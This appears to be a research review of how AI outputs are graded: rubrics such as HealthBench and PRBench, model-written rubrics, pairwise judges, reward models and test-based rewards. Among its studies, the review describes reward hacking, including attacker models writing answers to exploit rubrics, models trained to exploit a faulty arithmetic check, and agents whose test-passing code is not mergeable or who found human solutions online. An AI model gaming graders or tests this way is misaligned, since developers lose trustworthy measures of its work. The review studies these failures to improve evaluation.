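2. Criteria overlap. A clear essay is usually well organised too, so a formula that adds a score for clarity to a score for organisation counts some of the same merit twice.
3. No list is complete. A work may succeed or fail because of something that nobody thought to write down, and no combination of scores on the listed criteria will register it.

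The best reply is that holistic grades have no better claim to be correct. Sadler accepts that a teacher's judgment of quality can't be independently validated. If so, we can't tell from a gap between a holistic grade and an analytic one which is distorted. Diederich's readers, who had no preset criteria, agreed poorly with one another. Students can also challenge an analytic grade criterion by criterion, which is much harder with an overall impression. A grader can also score the criteria first and then make a separate overall judgment, which Sadler concedes avoids some of the problems of adding up scores.

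The evidence best supports the premise that no list of criteria is complete. A single bad answer with full marks shows that a list has a gap, and *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that finds such answers automatically. The strong correlations between criteria in Sunkavalli's audit are some evidence of overlap, although the halo effect may explain part of them. Overlap is a smaller problem, because the rubric's writer can merge criteria or change their weights. The premise that quality is judged as a whole may describe how graders think, but that doesn't make their judgments right.

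Sadler also leaves out some open-ended work that the objection doesn't apply to. If a piece of engineering only has to work, run efficiently and pass difficult test cases, those three criteria fully define its quality.

### HealthBench

A rubric written for a single request can include things that a general rubric could not anticipate. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical advice, has 5,000 conversations, each with its own rubric. Physicians wrote the criteria, 48,562 in all, and gave each one between −10 and 10 points, excluding zero. Positive points go to things a good reply should do, and negative points to things it should avoid. A language model then decides whether the reply meets each criterion, and the score for the conversation is

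score = (points for all the criteria met) / (total of the positive points available).

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give an example in which a clinician asks about a patient with haemophilia who is still bleeding into a joint and whose blood pressure is falling. The rubric they show has four criteria:

- tells the user to call for help within the first two sentences (+10)
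- fails to direct the user to emergency help (−10)
- mentions fluid resuscitation (+7)
- recommends factor replacement with a specific dose (+8)

The reply mentioned fluids, gave no dose and never told the clinician to call for help. It scored (7 − 10) / 25, or −.12. If it had opened by telling the clinician to call for help, it would have scored 17/25, or .68.

A single conversation can have a negative score. The official method averages all the conversations and then limits the result to between 0 and 1, according to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026). The code that Ravichandran and colleagues print instead raises each negative score to zero before averaging, as does *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a clinical test that borrows the formula. A model that scores −.4 on one conversation and .6 on another averages .10 by the official method and .30 by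 the second method, under which a harmful reply lowers the average no more than a useless one.

The weights are also open to dispute. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival medical test, criticizes HealthBench for not explaining why one criterion is worth more than another and for not tying the criteria to the strength of the medical evidence. It proposes deriving criteria from clinical guidelines instead. That would give each criterion a source, but it wouldn't determine whether calling for help should be worth 10 points or 20.

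To test the judge, OpenAI had physicians decide whether replies met 34 criteria that many conversations share. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed the 60,896 resulting verdicts. Two physicians judged nearly every case, and they disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases. Since 77 percent of verdicts were "met", two physicians who answered at random in that proportion would agree about 65 percent of the time. The physicians' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore only about .36.

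OpenAI's judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, with a macro F1 of .709. The F1 score for a verdict, such as "met", combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with the share of true cases it finds. Macro F1 gives the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" equal weight, so a judge can't do well by ignoring the rarer verdict. A judge that always answered "met" would match 77 percent of the verdicts but have a macro F1 of only about .44.

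This evidence covers only the criteria shared across conversations, which are a minority. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench rubrics to grade Google's AI summaries of medical information, and 85 percent of the criteria were each written for a single conversation. Judges may do better on those, since it's easier to see whether a reply names a particular drug than whether it hedges appropriately, but the physicians' verdicts don't test this.

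Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for the source of the disagreement. The choice of criterion accounted for only 3.6 to 6.9 percent of the variance in whether physicians disagreed. For a yes-or-no outcome, though, even 3.9 percent means that the disagreement rate on a typical criterion is about eight percentage points above or below the average, so rewriting the worst criteria could still help. The paper's most prominent figure, a residual of 81.8 percent, is harder to interpret because the calculation has no term for the reply being graded. The residual therefore includes real differences between good and bad replies as well as differences between physicians.

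The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a conversation lacked context or had an ambiguous question, but no higher than usual when the medicine itself was uncertain. Missing information explained only about 3 percent of the variance, but test writers can supply it.

### PRBench

For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a test of legal and financial advice, 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria. It uses the same range of points as HealthBench, but the experts first had to place each criterion in one of six levels, from critically important to critically detrimental. A second expert edited each task, and independent experts then marked every criterion "agree" or "disagree", agreeing with 93.9 percent of them.

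That figure shows that experts rarely objected to what was on the lists. It is weak evidence that the lists were complete, because experts who mark each line have nowhere to mark an omission. The writers were instructed to cover every aspect of a perfect response, which they can't do if Sadler's third premise is right.

PRBench's experts agreed more often than HealthBench's physicians did about whether replies met the criteria. On 101 tasks, the kappa between two experts was .59, and the kappa between the judge, GPT-4.1, and an expert averaged .61. These figures are comparable because Akyürek and colleagues compared the judge with one expert at a time. The comparison with HealthBench is looser because PRBench's criteria were specific to each task and their writers had to make them objective.

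### Faults in criteria

Many faults are easy to repair once someone notices them. The Washington and Ottawa examples come from *Chasing the Tail* (2025), and the double counting comes from the haemophilia rubric.

| Fault | Bad version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Two demands in one line | Names George Washington as the first US president and says he served two terms | One line for each fact |
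| Vague wording | The staffing plan is realistic | The plan needs no more nurses than the hospital employs |
| Double counting | +10 for telling the user to call for help early, and −10 for not directing them to emergency help | Keep the +10 and delete the −10 |
| Rewarding mention instead of correctness | Mentions the capital of Canada | States that the capital of Canada is Ottawa |

In the haemophilia rubric, the double counting made one omission worth 20 points out of 25. The physician may well have wanted a heavy penalty, but an explicit weight would be clearer than two lines that look independent. The 7 points for mentioning fluids could also go to a reply that told the clinician not to give them. Wording that line as "Recommends fluids to support blood pressure" would prevent this.

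Each repair can cause its own problem. Splitting a 10-point line into two 10-point lines doubles the weight of its subject. Splitting can also lose the connection between two demands. A line that requires the right diagnosis and a suitable treatment for it might become "names the right diagnosis" and "recommends a standard treatment", and a reply could then get credit for a standard treatment for some other disease. When replacing vague wording, the writer may choose whatever is easy to count. *Chasing the Tail* rejects "the response must be accurate" as vague and offers a requirement for exactly three examples as a model of specific wording, but a response could meet that requirement with three wrong examples.

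Some faults belong to the rubric as a whole rather than to any single criterion. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) lists several, including missing criteria, redundant criteria, and criteria that give good and bad answers nearly the same score. *EvidenceAgentBench* uses a simple check to catch another fault. It sends every criterion to the judge with an empty answer, and the judge must mark them all "not met". A criterion that awards points for avoiding a mistake would fail this check, because an empty answer avoids the mistake too.

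### Rubrics written by models

Few developers can hire 262 physicians, as OpenAI did for HealthBench, so many ask a language model to write the rubrics. In the simplest method, developers give the model the request and ask for criteria. Others also supply sample answers, or pairs of better and worse ones, and ask for criteria that tell them apart. Some developers train a smaller model to write rubrics.

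Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, tested whether such rubrics would reward a false answer over an honest one. They wrote 169 tasks that press for a firm conclusion which the supplied documents can't support, so the honest answer has to explain the gap. Each task has a certificate, a statement of what an answer may and may not claim, which the model writing the rubric never sees. The test then has four steps:

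1. A model reads the question and the documents and writes a rubric.
2. An attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score highly.
3. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, scores the attacker's answer and an honest one against the rubric.
4. A checker, also Opus 5, decides whether the attacker's answer breaks the certificate.

Qin and colleagues count a rubric as exploited if the attacker's answer breaks the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one. One task required a single figure for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents reported no trials on preventing infection and gave no such probability. The rubric, written by Claude Sonnet, gave full credit on one criterion for answering 0.0 percent, on the reasoning that no trials meant no effect. The attacker gave that answer and scored 100, while the honest answer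 scored 36.

Across 150 tasks, the attacker exploited from 8 percent of the rubrics written by Opus 5 to 26 percent of those written by GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 harder tasks the range was 36 to 98 percent, but the researchers had chosen those tasks because at least two of three reference models had failed on them. Telling the model writing the rubric to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the rate on the hard tasks from 36 to 22 percent for Opus 5 and from 67 to 49 percent for Sonnet 5, so the missing instruction explains only part of the problem.

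Rubrics based on the certificates were never exploited on the 45 hard tasks. This shows that a written rubric can resist the attacks if its writer already knows that the question has no answer. It is weaker evidence that someone without that knowledge could write such a rubric. The result also follows partly from the setup, since the checker used the same certificates.

The exact rates depend heavily on the checker. Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, the attacks on them and the scores fixed, and changed only the model that checked for violations. The share of rubrics judged exploited was 33 percent with Opus 5, 76 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol and 67 percent with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rates also depend on chance. When Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of 45 hard tasks, the attacker exploited some but not all of the rubrics for 27 tasks. A developer who writes one rubric per task and tests it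 once could easily misjudge how safe that model's rubrics are.

Yang and colleagues use the same kind of attack to repair rubrics before training. In their system, RubricArmor, an attacker writes a deliberately flawed answer that meets every criterion, and a separate judge confirms that the flaw is real and serious. Another model then revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the flawed answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds the other criteria intact. The cycle runs up to seven times and can stop earlier if there are no new revisions.

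To measure the result, they scored pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Rubrics written directly by a model identified the better answer 70.1 percent of the time, compared with 74.0 percent for the strongest rival method and 77.1 percent for RubricArmor. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer, averaging 4.7 criteria instead of 4.4 on one group of tests, so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them. When the attacker only described possible flaws instead of writing out a flawed answer, accuracy was lower, at 71.7 percent. Models trained on the repaired rubrics also did better on most tests.

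One of their examples shows why repairing a rubric can't make it complete. The rubric checked only whether an answer named Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also placed Paris in Asia got full marks. The repair added a check for that error. But the next answer could put Paris on the Rhine, and no rubric can list every possible error. A line such as "contains no false statements" covers them all, but the judge must then find the errors unaided. RubricArmor also depends on a judge's knowledge, because it can repair only the flaws that its own judge recognises.

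### Whether judges follow the rubric

A good rubric helps only if the judge applies it. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared human scores with those of five open models, which were given either the bare names of the criteria or the full rubric text. When the models gave a single holistic score, the full text improved agreement for all five. The quadratic weighted kappa of the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, rose from .53 to .60. But when the models scored several criteria, the full text lowered agreement in seven of ten comparisons. On a set of essays scored on six criteria, Llama's kappa fell from .32 to .24.

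Kucia and colleagues suggest that long descriptions of several criteria interfere with one another. The models may also have followed the text more literally than people do. English learners wrote the essays graded on six criteria, and Llama scored their grammar about one point lower on a five-point scale than people did. The prompts did not tell the models who the writers were, and human raters often make allowances for learners that no rubric mentions. Low agreement with people therefore doesn't prove that a model ignored the rubric.

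In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) looked for grading criteria in the internal activity of 25 small base models, which are not trained to follow instructions. They took 26 good essays from an English test and had another model damage one quality at a time, such as grammar or vocabulary. Two trained raters correctly identified the damaged quality in all 104 results. For each criterion, the researchers used the difference between a model's internal activity on the good and damaged versions as a "direction", which they could add to the model's activity while it graded.

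If the model used the criteria separately, adding the grammar direction should raise the score of an essay with damaged grammar more than adding the vocabulary direction would. But the matching direction raised scores only .007 points more than a mismatched one, about 2 percent of the effect. On the longer tasks, the models represented the criteria in partly distinct ways, but every direction that worked seemed to raise one general sense of quality.

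This looks like a halo effect, and the models may have learned it from human grading. But the result is only weak evidence about the judges developers use, because the largest model had about 10 billion parameters, the models' scores agreed only modestly with human ones, and the researchers measured a single overall score for each essay. A judge that scores grammar and vocabulary separately might distinguish them better.

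Instruction-trained judges can also apply a simpler rule in place of the rubric. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), 26 models marked essays from the Thai bar exam. A small OpenAI model gave a high mark whenever the final answer was correct, however poor the reasoning, and Claude Haiku 4.5 reduced the scale to two values, though most of the models did neither. *RubricEval* (2026) found that judges often misjudged whether a response had the required format, which a simple program could check. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found that, on research reports, judges agreed with people more on mandatory criteria than on optional ones.

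A developer can use the damaged essays to test any judge without access to its internal activity. The judge scores an essay on each criterion before and after someone damages only the grammar. If the argument score falls as much as the grammar score, the two scores are not measuring separate qualities.

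## Comparing two pieces of work instead of scoring one

A grader who can't decide whether a staffing memo deserves a 6 or a 7 may easily say it is better than another memo. Some examiners and AI developers therefore ask graders only to choose the better of two pieces of work, and use a statistical model to turn the choices into a scale.

### From choices to a scale

The method goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), he supposed that each specimen, such as a sample of handwriting, produces a reaction in the observer, who prefers whichever specimen seems better at that moment. Reactions to the same specimen vary, so the worse of two specimens sometimes wins. This happens less often the further apart they are in quality, so the share of wins shows how large the gap is.

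Thurstone's simplest version assumes that reactions vary along a bell curve. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, uses a more convenient curve. If θ_i and θ_j are the qualities of two pieces of work,

P(i beats j) = exp(θ_i − θ_j) / (1 + exp(θ_i − θ_j)).

Two equally good pieces each win half the time. If their scores, θ, differ by 1, the better piece wins 73 percent of the time. That rises to 88 percent for a gap of 2 and 95 percent for a gap of 3. A computer finds the scores that make the observed wins and losses most likely. Graders don't have to compare every pair. If memo A scores one unit higher than B, and B scores one unit higher than C, the model predicts that A will beat C 88 percent of the time, even if nobody has compared those two.

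A harsh grader thinks less of both memos, which leaves the gap between them unchanged, so the grader's severity doesn't affect the comparison. But because only the gaps matter, the scale has no zero. Adding 10 to every memo's θ changes none of the predictions, and the results don't show which memos are good enough to use.

### Comparative judgement in schools

*Comparative judgement for assessment* (Pollitt, 2012) proposes that examiners compare students' work as a whole instead of marking it. In one of Pollitt's pilots, 54 judges made 8,161 comparisons of 1,000 pieces of children's writing, with a reported reliability of .96. *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) describes a trial in which 23 teachers and examiners made 3,519 comparisons of 564 geography essays. Each essay appeared in about 12 comparisons, and the reliability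 was .97. In an earlier study, conventional marks for a similar question had an inter-rater reliability of .59.

That contrast makes comparison look better than it is, because each essay's place on the scale was based on about 12 judgments. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging the marks of 12 markers whose marks correlate at .59 would give a reliability of about .95. Walland and Benton (2026) note in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* that English exam boards commonly use a single marker. Part of the gain may therefore come from using more readers.

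Those extra readings take time. Whitehouse and Pollitt estimated that 60 judges, each working nearly 15 hours, could compare essays from all 23,000 of the exam's candidates. At the median of 133 seconds per comparison, those hours allow only about one comparison per essay. Matching the trial's rate of just over six per essay would take each judge about 88 hours.

The reliability figure is also doubtful. The usual statistic, scale separation reliability, is again the share of variance that is not due to error, but it takes the size of the error from the Bradley–Terry model itself. The geography essays had a standard deviation of 4.96 and a typical standard error of .81, which gives 1 − .81² / 4.96², or .97. But with a standard deviation that large, an essay one standard deviation better than another should win more than 99 percent of the time. Teachers are unlikely to have agreed so closely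 about essays that examiners struggle to mark consistently.

The likely cause is the way the software chose the pairs. After three rounds it switched to adaptive pairing, mostly matching essays of similar estimated quality to avoid wasting time on obvious choices. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) reports simulations in which adaptive pairing produced reliabilities above .8 from random data.

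For example, if every judge flipped a coin, some essays would win their first few comparisons by luck and move to the top of the scale. Adaptive software would then pair them with other lucky winners. They would lose half of these comparisons, as the model predicts for equally good essays, so the false gap between top and bottom would remain. Pairing them with essays from the bottom would shrink the gap, because they would also lose half of those comparisons, which is more than the model predicts.

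The essays' positions on the scale correlated at .63 with their original marks. If both methods had measured the same quality, with reliabilities of .97 for the comparisons and .59 for the marks, the expected correlation would have been about .76. A true reliability of about .67 for the comparisons would explain the shortfall. Alternatively, the judges may have valued something the markers did not. Several judges wrote that they had chosen an essay for the strength of its argument, but the mark scheme does not contain the words "argue" or "argument". Sadler would count that in favour of comparison, because the judges could reward a merit that nobody had listed.

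*Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) provides the most comprehensive evidence, reanalysing 101 sets of comparisons, mostly from education. Among sets with fewer than 52 comparisons per piece, average reliability was .92 with adaptive pairing and .85 without it. The paper also uses a more transparent check, which splits the judges into two random groups, fits a scale to each group's choices and correlates the two scales. Across all sets, the median was .79 on this check and .91 on the usual statistic. Some of that difference arises because each scale is fitted to only half the data.

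Advice on the number of comparisons is easy to misread, because each comparison involves two pieces of work. If a study collects 500 comparisons of 100 essays, it has five comparisons per essay, but each essay appears in ten. Kinnear and colleagues conclude that collecting ten times as many comparisons as there are pieces is generally sufficient. An earlier analysis they cite recommended that each piece appear in 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of .70 and in 26 to 37 for .90. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) uses simulations to recommend 41, but that recommendation is for estimating reliability accurately, which takes more data than producing a usable ranking.

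Schools have begun to give this work to language models. No More Marking, a company that runs comparative judgement for schools, reports in *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* that models made baffling errors when they marked single pieces but did much better at comparing pairs. Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could revolutionise assessment* reports that in a trial with 5,251 pupils, the AI's choices matched 81 percent of 3,640 human choices. In the company's previous assessment of that age group, human judges had agreed with each other 87 percent of the time. The six-point gap is only a rough guide, because the two figures come from different sets of pairs and agreement is easier when the two pieces in a pair differ more in quality.

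### Reward models trained on preferences

The Bradley–Terry model is also the standard way to turn human preferences into a training reward for AI. Developers show people two responses to the same request and record which one they prefer. They then train a reward model, a network that reads a request and a response and outputs a single number r. For each pair, training reduces

loss = −log P(preferred response wins),

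where P is the Bradley–Terry formula with r in place of θ. If the network puts the preferred response one unit ahead, the loss is .31. If it puts that response one unit behind, the loss is 1.31, so training pushes the two numbers apart in the right direction.

In the classroom, each geography essay got its place on the scale from judges who had read it. But a reward model scores responses that nobody has compared, using patterns it learned from other pairs. Like the regression in an essay-scoring engine, it can give weight to any feature that happens to predict people's choices.

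### Pairwise judges in training

During training, a developer can use a judge that compares responses instead of a reward model that scores each one alone. Jia, Yang and colleagues at the technology company Alibaba did this for creative writing, mostly in Chinese, in *Writing-Zero* (2025). Their judge reads two responses, writes principles that suit the request, critiques both and scores each from 0 to 10. They trained it on about 10,000 pairs with known human preferences, rewarding it when it gave the preferred response the higher score.

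Comparing every pair in a group of 16 responses would take 120 comparisons. Jia and colleagues instead pick one response at random as a temporary reference and compare the others with it. A response that beats the reference gets an advantage of +1, and any other response gets −1. If nearly all the responses win or nearly all lose, they discard the group, because the reference was probably unusually weak or strong. As with GRPO, a tiny difference between responses can count as much as a large one.

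They compared this method with ordinary GRPO training on a Bradley–Terry reward model, starting from the same base model. On 211 of the company's own writing requests, the base model scored 1.23, the model trained with the reward model 2.83, and the model trained with comparisons 3.84. These scores came from another reward model, which the researchers had fitted to human preferences on those requests. On a public writing benchmark, the model trained with the reward model scored higher than the one trained with comparisons (8.87 to 8.29), even though it had begun to produce largely unreadable text. At least one of the two automatic graders was therefore badly wrong, and the unreadable text suggests it was the public benchmark's.

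People also compared two versions that had started from a better-trained model. On 166 requests, they preferred the version trained with comparisons 28 times and the version trained with the reward model 18 times, and called the other 120 equal. If the 46 preferences had been decided by coin flips, a split at least this uneven would occur nearly one time in five, so this is weak evidence for training with comparisons.

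The pairwise judge trained the policy better even though it was less accurate than the reward model. It picked the response people preferred in 57.5 percent of creative-writing pairs, compared with 64.7 percent for the reward model. The pairwise judge may have worked better in training because its mistakes were harder to exploit. But the experiment changed both the kind of grader and the training method, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from comparing responses.

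*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, February 2026) is a cleaner test. It uses a general language model as the judge, without training it for the job. The judge follows fixed instructions for writing criteria. For each pair, it lists how the two responses differ, writes weighted criteria to fit those differences, and gives each criterion a verdict from −2 to 2. A program then takes the weighted average of the verdicts. Suppose the first of two hospital memos cites the staffing rule, the second has better cost figures, and positive verdicts favor the first. If the judge gives the rule a weight of 3 and a verdict of +1, and costs a weight of 1 and a verdict of −2, the average is (3 − 2) / 4, or .25, and the first memo wins.

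The researchers also built a version that scored each response alone under the same principles. On four benchmarks of human preferences and correct answers, the pairwise version averaged 89.4 percent and the single-response version averaged 86.1 percent. Much of the advantage seems to come from letting the judge see how the responses differ before it chooses the criteria. When the judge wrote criteria from the request alone, its accuracy on one benchmark fell from 90.7 to 86.2 percent, about the same as when responses were scored one at a time.

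They then trained the same policy on the same data with three different rewards. Its average on five public tests was 68.4 with a conventional reward model, 69.4 with single-response scoring and 71.3 with comparisons. Almost three-quarters of the gain over the reward model came from JudgeMark-v2, which tests how well a model grades writing. The score on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, fell by one point. The other three tests measure instruction following and factual knowledge, so the results are only weak evidence of whether people would prefer the policy's writing.

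### Order, length and cycles

When a judge compares two responses, the order in which it reads them can affect its verdict, an error that single scoring doesn't have. When Jia and colleagues (2025) collected example verdicts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it favoured the first response about 60 percent of the time, even though every pair appeared in both orders. Their own judge initially favoured the second response.

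Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good texts 60 percent of the time. In the Bradley–Terry formula, this adds about 0.4 to the first text's lead. A text that is one unit better will then win 80 percent of the time if it comes first and 64 percent if it comes second. Training brought the Alibaba judge close to an even split between first and second position on average, but individual verdicts can still depend on the order. For its benchmark tests, the Open Rubric System runs each comparison in both orders and records a tie if the verdicts conflict. Running both orders doubles the number of calls to the judge, and it can't detect a preference for length because the same response is longer in both orders.

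Comparisons can also contradict one another. Suppose memo A beats B because it is cheaper, B beats C because it is clearer, and C beats A because it is safer. No set of θ values can fit this cycle, because θ values put the memos in a single order. If each memo wins its favourable comparison 80 percent of the time, the Bradley–Terry model will rate all three as equal and predict a 50 percent chance of either memo winning any comparison. A hospital that saw only the scale would conclude that the memos were interchangeable, even though the judges had clear views about each pair.

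A judge that writes new criteria for every pair can prefer memo A to B, B to C, and C to A, even if it applies the criteria consistently. If training uses a random reference, A then earns +1 when the reference is B and −1 when it is C.

### When the better answer is still wrong

The better of two pieces of work can still be unusable. Suppose a hospital requires one nurse for every five patients at night, so a ward with 30 patients needs six. Two memos are equally clear and careful, but one recommends five nurses and the other recommends four. A judge would be right to prefer the first because it comes closer to the requirement, but the hospital can't use either memo because both recommend too few nurses.

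If the policy writes 16 memos that all recommend too few nurses, some will still beat the reference memo, and training will make those more likely. Even a perfect check for order effects or a hundred more judges wouldn't reveal the problem, because the winning memos really are better than the reference. GRPO has the same weakness when it compares scores within a group, but there the developer can at least see that all the scores are low.

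Graders can include an anchor, such as a memo that experienced managers consider just good enough, and reject anything that loses to it. Somebody then has to decide what is good enough, a decision that comparison had let the graders avoid. Graders can also check each response on its own. The Open Rubric System can add or subtract a fixed amount for each requirement that a program can verify, so both memos would lose marks for breaking the staffing rule. If training uses GRPO, however, a penalty that every memo in a group receives cancels out. The developer would have to discard the whole group or include a memo with six nurses.

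## Rewards that a program can check

A program can count the nurses in a staffing memo and compare the number with the hospital's rule. It gives the same result every time, which no judge or panel of examiners can guarantee. In mathematics and coding, developers can base the whole reward on checks like this.

### Answers, proofs and tests

The simplest check in mathematics uses a reference answer. The model puts its final answer in a marked place, and a program extracts it, treats forms like 1/2 and 0.5 as the same, and compares it with the reference answer. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the developer then doesn't need a separate reward model, which makes training cheaper.

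A proof checker such as Lean needs no answer key. The model writes its proof in a formal language, and the checker accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier results. The weak point is the translation of the original problem into the formal language. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, so a careless translation can make a hard problem easy. The checker will then accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

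The usual check for code is a test suite, a set of inputs with the outputs that a correct program should produce. METR is a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, and one task in its *Research Update* (2025) was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a line of text without splitting an emoji. The human developers had written 26 tests for the function. In one test, the text is three emoji (a tulip, a slice of pizza and a pointing hand), and the correct output for the second position is the pizza.

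Program checks almost always give the same result when rerun, though tests that depend on timing or a network connection sometimes don't. This makes long training runs possible, because an accurate check has no slight bias, such as a judge's preference for long memos, that could build up over many updates. Its strictness can't drift either, so the developer doesn't have to keep comparing it with new human grades.

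A check that accepts a wrong answer once will accept it every time, so the policy can learn to produce it. Egashira and colleagues trained arithmetic models with a faulty check that accepted any answer containing "python", and the models learned to give such answers.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. If a model does the same, a program that compares only final answers gives it full marks, and training then makes the model more likely to repeat the mistake. Chen and colleagues call this spurious reasoning in their rubric survey and describe rubrics that score the intermediate steps to catch it. A judge usually has to apply those rubrics, which makes the grading somewhat less repeatable.

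Guessing causes the same problem. Suppose a model can solve 10 percent of a set of four-option questions and guesses on the rest. It will get about 32.5 percent right, and more than two-thirds of its rewarded answers will be guesses. Lucky guesses may largely cancel over a long run, as other random errors do, but the errors from a shortcut that works on a whole class of problems will not cancel.

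### Code that passes its tests

METR gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The projects' developers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. The agent didn't see the developers' tests, and its code passed all of them 38 percent of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR threw out several runs because the agent had found the human solution online.

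METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's attempts by hand, and none was good enough to add to the project without more work. Four had passed the developers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting rules, and one had a fault in its main function that the developers' tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix an attempt that had passed. However, four attempts is a very small sample, and the projects' own developers might have been more forgiving than METR's staff.

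METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) addressed both weaknesses. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it into main means accepting it.) The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark that grades code changes with tests. Four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models and 47 changes written by people, which the projects had accepted years before. METR did not tell the maintainers which changes were written by AI and which by people.

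The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human changes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. After this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24 percentage points below the pass rate on the tests, compared with 35 points before it. Even then, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed.

The 68 percent acceptance rate shows how noisy this holistic grading is. A maintainer had already accepted every one of those human changes, and the reviewers rated them on average about 90 percent of the way to acceptable, yet they rejected about a third. Some rejections may reflect standards that have risen since. The adjustment also assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI code as often as good human code, which nobody has checked.

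Many of the AI changes failed on style, which better instructions might fix, and METR stresses that the agents had one attempt and no feedback. But others didn't solve the problem or broke something else, which are faults that tests are meant to catch. Tests seem to reject valid changes less often than they pass bad ones. When maintainers looked at changes that had failed the tests, they found a valid one on only one of 27 tasks. In training, passing bad work is more dangerous than rejecting good work, because the policy is rewarded for faults the tests miss. All five models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may well write cleaner code.

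### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed that a model's score can rise during training even when the reward doesn't depend on whether its answers are correct. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, with GRPO and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Accuracy rose by 29.1 percentage points when they rewarded correct answers and by 21.4 when they gave out rewards at random. It also rose by 24.1 points when they rewarded answers that matched a wrong key, and by 13.8 when they rewarded only the right format.

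A random reward should have no effect on average, since good and bad answers are equally likely to receive it. Shao and colleagues trace the gain to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far an update can raise the probability of a word. The limit is proportional to the word's current probability. With a 20 percent limit, a word with a probability of 0.50 can rise to 0.60, while a word at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Random updates therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does often. This model often worked through problems by writing code, which was correlated with correct answers. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, the share of answers that used code rose from about 65 percent to over 90 percent with spurious rewards.

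Wu and colleagues suspected that the model had already seen the test. They gave it the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.8 percent for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. It never did this on a newer set of problems. They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Only correct rewards produced steady gains on these, while random rewards made training unstable and reversed rewards quickly damaged the model.

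Some of the original gain may have come from prompt formatting rather than recall. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained model did much better without the standard chat formatting, and that training largely brought it up to that level. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that claimed gains in reasoning should at least exceed what a sensible prompt achieves without training.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both main explanations for the gains from random rewards. They calculate that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal of its own. It makes the model's answers less varied, which alone doesn't make them more accurate. They also report gains in Llama and QwQ, so leaked test problems can't fully explain the effect. Llama is the more informative case because QwQ comes from the same developer as Qwen. But Wu and colleagues found that random rewards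 did little for Llama or made it worse.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers in the network that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which comes close to assuming its conclusion.

Even if the program marked the answers correctly, it was a mistake to read a higher score as evidence that the reward had taught the model mathematics. A control run with random rewards would expose this mistake, as would test questions written after the model's training data was collected. Developers who train on a judge's scores need the same control run, since part of their gain may be unrelated to what the judge scores highly.

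### Level on the benchmarks, apart at work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines benchmark results into a single index, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), staff graded models by hand on tasks from Epoch's own work, using the standard they expect of an employee. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met the standard on any task.

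An earlier round had produced the reverse pattern. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave both Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra an average of 65 percent, although *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put GPT-6 Astra ahead on the index at the time. That round had only 11 tasks, so large differences on two or three of them could account for most of a 17-point gap. The result is therefore better evidence that the index misses something than that one model is 17 points better at office work.

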